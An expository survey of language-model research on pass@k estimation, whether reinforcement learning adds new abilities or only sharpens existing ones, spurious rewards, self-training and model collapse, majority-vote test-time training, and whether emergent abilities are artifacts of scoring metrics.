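The score on a test is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. The usual estimate, introduced by OpenAI researchers in 2021 for testing programming models, is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. Any k of the attempts are a fair sample of what the model would do in k tries, so the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average. Putting c/n into the first formula instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. With one right answer in ten attempts and k = 5, the first formula gives 41%, while the unbiased estimate is 50%.

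Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 1% of attempts. If training raises one rate to 60% and lowers the other to zero, the average single-attempt score rises from 1% to 30%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

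| Attempts allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model's success rate is thirty times the base model's. The rates are equal at 69 attempts, and beyond that the base model's is higher because it will eventually solve both problems.

A measured success rate of zero in such a comparison never proves that the true rate is zero. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

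### Do base models catch up?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as k grew and often overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made the model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, an effect often called sharpening, and that the model sometimes lost the ability to produce others.

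Cai and colleagues trained five models with ordinary reinforcement learning and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on two years of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. Only some of their results show the pattern clearly.

| Model and test | pass@1, before and after | pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 9.2%, 12.4% | 73.6%, 55.4% |
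| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 49.8%, 66.4% | 95.4%, 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 1.1%, 0.0% | 40.0%, 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 0.0%, 10.0% | 12.2%, 36.7% |

Across all fifteen pairs of model and test, pass@256 rose in seven, fell in six and stayed the same in two, with an average change of −0.5 percentage points. Sharpening is therefore a common but not inevitable result of this training.

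Wang, Shen and colleagues offer a reason for the losses. They trained a very small language model to find routes through a network of 100 points, first on examples and then with rewards for its own attempts. During reinforcement learning, the model found correct routes that were missing from the examples, which helped it generalise. But its answers kept getting less varied, even after it got every training problem right. A reward of 1 for any correct route does not encourage the model to keep more than one, so whichever route it happens to favour can replace the others. The model then has fewer alternatives to try on a new problem where its favoured method fails.

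Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model preserved more variety but reduced accuracy somewhat. Q-learning, another training method, preserved variety without this drop in accuracy when it also rewarded individual steps. These results come from a one-layer network, so they show how variety can be lost, but not how much is lost in large models.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand tries on average, and its pass@256 would be 23%. If it could narrow each problem down to 50 plausible numbers that included the answer, its pass@256 would be over 99%. A base model's high score at large k may therefore include problems it cannot solve by sound reasoning.

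Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right, as judged by another language model. By this measure, reinforcement learning improved scores on AIME even at large k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model might reach right answers by guessing. They read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that, for most of them, at least one of the base model's right answers had sound reasoning. They also tested programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

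The stricter measure depends on a model's ability to spot bad reasoning. It also assumes that the written steps produced the answer, which may be false. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers changed when they cut its reasoning short at various points. The importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 kinds of puzzle and ended close to zero on 18, which suggests that the model's answer was already fixed before it started writing. On puzzles where the reasoning mattered little, training the model to answer directly gave similar gains in accuracy.

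These results weaken both sides of the dispute. A model may get a right answer through a reliable skill that its poor written reasoning does not show, or write good reasoning for an answer it reached some other way. Testing it repeatedly on new problems of the same kind would give better evidence, because lucky guesses will not keep succeeding.

### Longer training and new combinations

Another reply is that most experiments stop training too early. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference model, which they regularly replaced with a newer version of the model being trained. The trained model did well on some puzzles that the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. When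 many attempts were allowed (large k), the gains were greatest on tasks where the original was weakest, and there was little or no gain on some mathematics tests.

The result supports a real difference between short and long training only if the original model's failures were not just a matter of format. A model that does not understand what form of answer an unusual puzzle requires can fail every time even if it could solve the puzzle, and learning the format would then look like a new ability.

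A more precise account is that training improves the parts of a skill, which makes combinations of them possible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a chain of steps succeeds only if every step does. If each of five steps has an independent 30% chance of success, the chain succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 70% raises the chain's to 17%, and training can do this without rewarding a single successful chain.

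To test this, they invented notations for four algebraic systems. One describes movements along a line, with distances written in base 7 using letters for digits. For example, FWD (ad), three steps forward, and BACK (ef), 33 steps back, combine to give BACK (ec), 30 steps back. They rewarded models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only for single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

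The trained models succeeded at least one time in eight on 22.6% of the test problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts. Their average success rate on this 22.6% was 60%. For an expression with five operations, that requires getting each step right about 90% of the time. Success rates on whole expressions also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

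A change from no success in 128 attempts to 60% is far too large to be chance, but 128 failures do not show that the original model could not solve the problem. A model with the 0.24% success rate in the example would have a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. Wang, Li and colleagues call a problem unsolvable if the success rate is below about 2.3%, so their conclusion depends on accepting a threshold of about that size. The steps also involved familiar material presented in an unfamiliar form, such as ordinary addition and the turns of a Rubik's cube.

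The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, though this mostly did not happen with Qwen models. Training raises the average reward over all the problems, which can increase even while particular skills decline.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model text operations with meaningless names, so it could not have seen them before. Reinforcement learning on problems that applied two operations in a row then helped with problems that applied three or more, but reinforcement learning on single operations alone did not. Perhaps the algebra problems were easier to chain because the models already knew how to work through a long expression one step at a time. If so, practising single operations is enough when a model can already combine them, but otherwise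 it has to practise combining them too.

### Adding a few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues tried to supply information missing from the reward by training models on solutions written by a teacher model. They first had the student model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the problems it rarely or never solved. The teacher then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems in each round. The student trained on the solutions and then practised by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated this procedure three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. The new versions solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the originals had never solved in 256 attempts.

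Because the training included worked solutions, this does not test whether reinforcement learning alone adds abilities. If a teacher demonstrates a method that the student lacked, the student's new ability may come from the demonstration. Reinforcement learning might have made that ability reliable, but the published comparisons do not include a model trained on the solutions alone, so they cannot show how much the solutions and reinforcement learning each contributed.

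Some of the 226 newly solved problems may also be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it does, it still has a 72% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts without any further training. Sampling the original models again would have shown how many problems went from unsolved to solved by chance.

The scores give another reason for doubt. In the paper's tests, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts, while its developer, DeepSeek, reported a first-attempt score of about 86% on the same competition. Something in the paper's set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length, must have lowered the model's scores. If there was such a limit, part of the gain after training could come from learning to finish answers within it. The paper also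 gives two figures for one trained model's first-attempt score on MATH500, 63.9% and 46.1%, and the higher one matches the score it lists elsewhere for two attempts.

The study by Wang, Li and colleagues, which used invented problems and no teacher, provides stronger evidence for new combinations, but it covers only one narrow kind of problem. The curriculum study used real competition problems, so its result would matter more in practice if it held up.

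### Rewards that carry no information

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, compared training with correct rewards to training with incorrect or random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, gained 29.1 percentage points on MATH500 when rewarded for right answers, 24.1 when rewarded only for answers that matched a wrong label, and 21.4 when rewarded at random. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from the incorrect or random rewards, or got worse.

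Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had the ability behind the gain. This does not explain how training on such rewards could improve the model. If a coin toss decides each reward, training should raise the probability of every kind of answer as often as it lowers it, and the changes should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues traced the drift to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of attempts can change a token's probability. The new probability can usually be at most 1.2 times the old one. Under that limit, a token at 2% cannot rise above 2.4%, while a token at 85% could rise to 102%, so the limit never affects it. Because clipping holds back unlikely tokens but not likely ones, random rewards can gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards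 no longer gave a reliable gain.

Whether training with random rewards helps depends on the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solution as a Python program, even when it cannot run the code, and its answers are right more often when it does. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing such programs from 65% to over 90%. The same increase would not help a model that never writes programs, and it would harm one that writes them badly.

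This habit can explain only part of the gain. The share of answers with programs rose by at most 35 percentage points, so this change alone could add 21.4 points to the score only if answers with programs were right at least 61 percentage points more often than other answers. The model must also have improved in some other way, such as giving its final answer in the form that the checker expects. Such an improvement in form might help explain why wrong labels worked, since an attempt can match a wrong label only if it gives a definite answer in the right form.

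Contamination is another possible cause. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of MATH500 problems, and it completed more than half of them word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. If a model has memorised many answers, anything that makes it more consistent may help it recall them. Contamination and clipping can both contribute, because clipping strengthens outputs that are already likely, and memorised answers often are.

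Given these results, gains by Qwen models on well-known mathematics tests are weak evidence that a reward taught them anything. Thinking Machines chose a Llama model for its main mathematics experiments for a similar reason. A run with random rewards would be a useful control in any such study, because only gains larger than that run's can be due to the information in the rewards. Morris and colleagues, who rewarded only correct answers, also found that Llama hardly improved when they trained fewer than five parameters, while Qwen gained about five percentage points when they trained just one.

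### What counts as a new ability?

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle produce any finite text, including a correct proof of an open problem. By that standard, even a network with random weights would already have every ability, and training could never add one. Any useful claim about what a base model can do therefore has to include a limit on the number of attempts.

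The right limit on the number of attempts depends on the use. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, which may be practical if a proof checker can pick out the right one. Without a checker, someone would have to find the right answer among them, and the most common answer might well be wrong. At a success rate of 60%, the most common answer among a hundred attempts is very likely to be right. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an ability usable without a checker, which is a large practical gain even if the base model's pass@256 was just as high.

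An ability can also be new because it combines familiar parts. The experiments with invented operations give good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such combinations, including some that the original model would need hundreds or thousands of attempts to find. The evidence from established mathematics tests is much less clear, because guessing, answer formats and memorised problems can all produce similar results.

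A model cannot start learning to solve a problem from rewards alone if every attempt fails and its training set has no easier problems that use any of the required skills. Every attempt then receives the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. It needs another source of information, such as a worked solution, more pre-training or easier problems.

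## Can a model improve by training on its own output?

A language model can write far more text than people can, so a developer might hope to improve it using only its own output. In the simplest version, the developer samples text from the model, trains a successor on it, and repeats.

With unlimited samples and a perfect learner, the best possible successor to a model is an exact copy of it. If the old model's distribution is Q and the successor's is R, the successor's average loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖R), where D is the divergence between the two. Zenil and colleagues point out that only the second term depends on the successor, and that it reaches its minimum, zero, when R equals Q.

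### What finite samples lose

Suppose a model gives a rare word a probability of 1%. The developer samples 100 words from it and trains a successor whose probabilities match the word frequencies in that sample. The rare word has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample (0.99¹⁰⁰), in which case its probability falls to zero and no later generation can recover it. If each generation is trained this way, the chance that the word has been lost rises to 53% by the second generation and to more than 80% by the tenth.

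On average, sampling errors raise the word's share as much as they lower it, so its mean share across many such chains stays at 1%. Every chain eventually ends with a single word, and in about one chain in a hundred, it is this word.

Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two words drawn from the model differ. Each generation of N samples reduces this chance by a fraction 1/N on average, so with 100 samples it halves in about 69 generations. With a million samples, halving takes about 690,000 generations, but a word with a one-in-a-million probability still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

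### Model collapse

In a 2023 preprint and a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of degeneration "model collapse". *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the preprint's experiments tested simple statistical models, image models and language models, kept the number of samples the same in every generation, and always drew them from the previous model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov's team distinguished early collapse, in which models lose rare outcomes, from late collapse, in which their output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

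Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether collapse depends on discarding the old data. Developers' training sets have tended to grow rather than be replaced, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each generation, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it.

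When each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, the loss on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next. By the eighth generation, a model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. The size of the training set did not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic set also got worse, though more slowly. The falls in loss are weaker evidence of improvement, because the growing training set also gave each successive model more training steps.

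GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether keeping the original data helps but did not test whether people have to write that data.

The researchers also analysed a simpler case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation's labels come from the previous fit, with fresh noise. If the first fit has an error of 1, the later errors are:

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace them with a larger synthetic set each time | Accumulate |
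|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds its own noise to all the earlier noise. If the data accumulates instead, the i-th generation's labels make up only 1/i of the data when they enter, so their noise adds 1/i² as much to the squared error as the first generation's did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error from this noise stays bounded however many generations are trained.

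The bound shows that accumulation limits the damage, but the error never falls below that of the first model. Image models also got worse with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces they generated still varied in major features such as sex but lost details such as glasses.

### Is collapse avoidable?

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. *Context Collapse* reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further progress.

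Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a loop avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture of real and synthetic data with training on the same amount of real data. The results in the last column of the table meet the first standard but not the second. The error levels off at 64% above its starting point, whereas the same amount of real data would have reduced it almost to zero.

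Later work has narrowed both claims. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely despite it. Zenil and colleagues reject the idea that the real share must stay above some fixed level. In their simplest model, each generation mixes a fraction α of the true distribution with the previous model's. The original error vanishes if α is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive generations, because these fractions add up to infinity, but half the error remains if α is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. With finite samples, the sample size must also grow fast enough to keep the noise small.

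In 2026, researchers still did not agree on how to describe model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. A developer who keeps the original data can reasonably expect to avoid a runaway decline, but has no reason to expect unfiltered synthetic data to be as useful as real data.

### When checking is easier than producing

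A model can improve by training on its own outputs if it also selects which ones to learn from. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly and, when checking its answers, approves 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it approves 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the approved answers are right. A successor trained to imitate only the approved answers should also get about 64% right, even though nobody supplied labels.

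Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation–verification gap. If J is a model's average score, f the original model and f′ the model reweighted by its own checks, then

gap = J(f′) − J(f)

The gap is 24 percentage points in the example. It would be zero if the model approved right and wrong answers equally often.

The researchers measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers to each question. On school mathematics, small models had no useful gap under nearly every checking method, even though they got some answers right. With the more reliable methods, larger models removed a larger share of their errors.

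The gap also depended on the task. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but checking its answers added at most 0.3 points. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, checking raised the same model's score from 9% to 26%, while models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing. The smaller models apparently could not check a filled-in grid reliably, although this is easy in theory.

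When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The example suggests that this happens because the second round starts with answers the model has already accepted. If the model judges them the same way again, checking them removes none of the remaining errors.

Part of the measured improvement came from learning the required answer format rather than from checking. This is why two models scored higher after the first round than the answers they had trained on. The models' answers also became less varied. Repeated rounds raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k, perhaps because the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

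### Moving good answers into the usual output

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gains from training a model on its own output as sharpening, which adds no information but makes the model usually give good answers that it previously gave only rarely.

In the simplest version of their theory, the model's best answer is the complete response with the highest probability under the model. Picking the most probable token at each step does not always find that response. Suppose a response starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response starting with A has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. Picking one token at a time leads to A, although the most probable response starts with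 B.

A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable one may take an enormous search. One sharpening method samples many responses to each question, keeps the most probable one, and trains the model on the responses it kept. After training, the model produces in one attempt the kind of response that previously took many attempts to find.

The cost depends on how often the original model gives its best response. Huang and colleagues define

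C = E[1 / p(best response)]

where E is the average over questions. If the best response has a probability of 1% on every question, C is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and read their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. For long responses, C can be astronomically large. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this cost for some simple kinds of model, but nobody has proved this for ordinary language models.

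In one set of experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often gave better results than choosing the most probable token at each step. The researchers then trained two models on responses chosen the first way. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 19% relative to the starting point for Phi-3.5-Mini, and by 9% for Mistral-7B, whose gain had a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, because the researchers tested model and task combinations that had already looked promising and reported the best version from each training run.

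The theorems are about finding probable responses, which may not be correct. In these experiments, correct responses tended to be more probable, but there were exceptions. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a good guide to correctness. In other cases, the method favoured short answers, which are more probable because they contain fewer tokens, and so left out the reasoning the model needed. The target is also fixed, so once the model always gives the original model's most probable response, further sharpening of this kind has no effect.

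### Training on a majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) to train a model on test questions without showing it the correct answers. They had the model answer each question 64 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Attempts that matched this answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
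|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8%, 0% | 40.8%, 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7%, 69.2% | 89.6%, 90.9% |

The trained models also outperformed the majority vote that supplied their first labels. On a set of American competition problems, single answers from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were correct more often than the original model's majority vote, by over 20 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues describe this as exceeding the training signal.

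A model that perfectly copied the original votes could not have done this. But the researchers took a new vote at each step, so the labels changed as the model improved. Suppose 22% of the attempts at a question give one wrong answer and 20% give the right one, so the first vote is probably wrong. If training on other questions reduces the model's calculation errors, the right answer's share may rise to 30% and win the next vote. The model has then exceeded its first labels, but not the whole series of labels it trained on.

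Zuo and colleagues also point out that rewards can be accurate even when labels are not. On AIME, the vote initially gave the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Most attempts were wrong in different ways, so they did not match the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0.

This figure is less impressive than it looks because the model got only about 13% of its answers right. Giving every attempt a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When the vote is wrong, only wrong attempts receive a reward, so any improvement on that question has to come mainly from what the model learns from other questions.

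Some of what the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned may not have been mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%, and its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, it did worse on these problems than on harder ones, which suggests that it often failed because its answers rambled or were badly formatted. The Llama result is better evidence that the votes helped, because random rewards alone can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores considerably but do little for Llama models.

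### When the vote is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong votes, one of which is chance. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the most popular wrong answer 25%, the wrong answer gets more votes almost 30% of the time with 64 attempts, but less than 2% of the time with 1,000.

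The other cause is bias, in which the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the percentages in the example are reversed, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues note that a system generally cannot detect this bias without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the effects of chance. Most later versions of TTRL still rely on how often an answer occurs, according to *MS-TTRL* (2026).

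In the worst case, training turns a model's slight preference for a wrong answer into complete agreement on it. Each round rewards the most common answer, which makes it more common. Once every attempt gives that answer, every attempt receives the same reward and learning stops. The model is then as consistent as one that has learned the right answer, so its own votes can't distinguish the two cases. The loss of variety that Song and colleagues found is consistent with this collapse, although they used a different method and measured it only indirectly.

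In the failed runs that Zuo and colleagues report, by contrast, the model's answers stayed highly varied throughout training with unsuitable settings for temperature or batch size. TTRL also helped less when the model had less prior knowledge. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, the smaller model gained 17 percentage points, compared with 45 on the easiest. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong and otherwise using the votes to rule out unlikely answers. This should reduce the damage from weak majorities, but it can't correct a strong majority that is wrong.

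### Does progress need a criterion from outside?

Zenil and colleagues conclude that a system does not improve just by matching its own output distribution, and that it must also judge proposed changes by a criterion that does more than reproduce its current output. They call a training loop closed to the extent that its targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of what is correct. By this definition, self-play in chess is not closed, because the program cannot change the rules. A system that writes proofs for a reliable proof checker is not closed either.

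Their theorem supports only the first part of this conclusion. It shows that exact imitation does not systematically move a model in any direction, assuming the successor has unlimited data and is trained only to match its predecessor. Training a model on its own answers after filtering, sharpening or voting has a different objective, so the theorem does not apply. Self-distillation is not exact imitation either, which is how a student network can outperform its teacher.

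Zenil and colleagues recognise this, and say that any objective that moves the successor in a useful direction should count as part of the system. But such an objective can come from the model itself. Models improved using a majority vote, which depends only on their own answers, and using a response's probability, which depends only on their own weights. One could reply that people wrote the test questions, and that the model's preferences reflect human text from pre-training. But if those count as outside criteria, no existing language model could ever be in a closed loop, so none could provide a counterexample to the claim that closed loops cannot improve.

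The case for an outside criterion is stronger for continued improvement. The data-processing inequality limits what a self-training loop can learn about the world, and the tiny gaps on trivia questions are consistent with that limit. The inequality does not rule out further progress in mathematics. The evidence that these loops stop improving there is experimental, and it comes from a few rounds of training on school and competition problems, using models that are now old and fairly simple checking methods.

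Whether a check can contradict the model also matters more than where the check came from. A model that knows the rules of logic could write its own proof checker. If the program was correct, it would reject an invalid proof even if all the model's attempts contained the same mistake, whereas a vote among those attempts would accept it. Zenil and colleagues ask a similar question, whether a system keeps ways for its current beliefs to be proved wrong. They add that open-ended progress is harder than chess because the system may also have to improve its tests, which requires a way to tell a better test from one that merely agrees with the system more often.

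## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or made by the metric?

As developers train larger versions of a language model, its loss usually falls smoothly, but its score on a particular test may stay at the level of guessing through several sizes and then rise steeply. The larger model often learned from much the same text as the smaller ones, so the training text does not seem to explain the jump. The jump may instead come from how the test scores the model's output.

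### The first reports

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have foreseen it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work, including these:

| Task | Model | Parameters when the ability appeared |
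|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |
| Benefiting from written intermediate steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million |

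GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context benchmark, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, apparently just because it was larger.

Wei and colleagues warned that a score that counts only perfect answers can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that the loss was already falling while the scores were still near chance. But jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose between given answers, so they thought the scoring was at best part of the explanation.

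### How an all-or-nothing score makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the objection precise. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the model gets each token right with probability e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But arithmetic tests usually accept an answer only if every token is right. For an answer of L tokens with independent errors, the probability of success is

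e^(−L × loss)

The table shows the effect for answers of ten tokens.

| Each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second row and the third, the model makes only 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but its score rises by 49 percentage points. A small test makes the improvement look even more sudden. The model in the first row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 90% chance of scoring zero and seeming to have no ability.

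GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this account. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, these scores would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The second increase in size was also much larger than the first. For each doubling in size, the estimated accuracy per digit rose by about 19 percentage points before the supposed jump and 13 points during it.

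### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or change to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance.

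They also examined BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models. At most 5 of its 39 metrics showed possible jumps. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities, exact match and one that gives a point when the model's most probable option is correct. The paper does not report what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, which makes these figures harder to interpret. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

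Some reported jumps may be due to chance. Searching about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families means looking through 88,000 combinations (the paper puts the total at about a million), and among that many, a few noisy curves would look like jumps.

In a third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. As small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the number of reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off jumped. Networks that recognise handwritten characters also showed a jump when they had to give several correct answers in a row to score a point.

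The vision tests prove that a metric can create a jump, and the arithmetic tests are strong evidence that one did for GPT-3. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not rule out real jumps.

The smoother score is also not always the right one. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong token may not run. To someone who needs the whole answer, a rise from 11% to 60% is a large change in what the model can do. Edit distance is better for anticipating the improvement, but exact match may be closer to what the user cares about. Schaeffer and his co-authors accept that the best metric depends on human preferences.

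### Thresholds that remain

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

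Du and colleagues then graded the exam questions with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. No model scored below 0.75 before its loss reached the threshold.

The models' Brier scores did improve earlier, but a model can improve this score without learning any answers. A model that puts 100% on one of four options at random is wrong three times in four and scores 1.5 on average. It can halve that score by putting 25% on each option instead. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement on the Brier score might likewise come from lower confidence.

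The thresholds make prediction harder, but they are not quite jumps, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Du and colleagues used continuous scores only for the exam questions, so it is unclear whether exact-match scoring explains the thresholds in mathematics. The 2.2 figure also applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

Some thresholds follow from a model's design. Language models calculate in a fixed number of successive stages, called layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty. Changing the metric would not enable a model with too few layers to solve the task.

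### When the random seed decides

Most published curves have one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small networks at each size. Networks of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two groups, one high and one low, with few in between.

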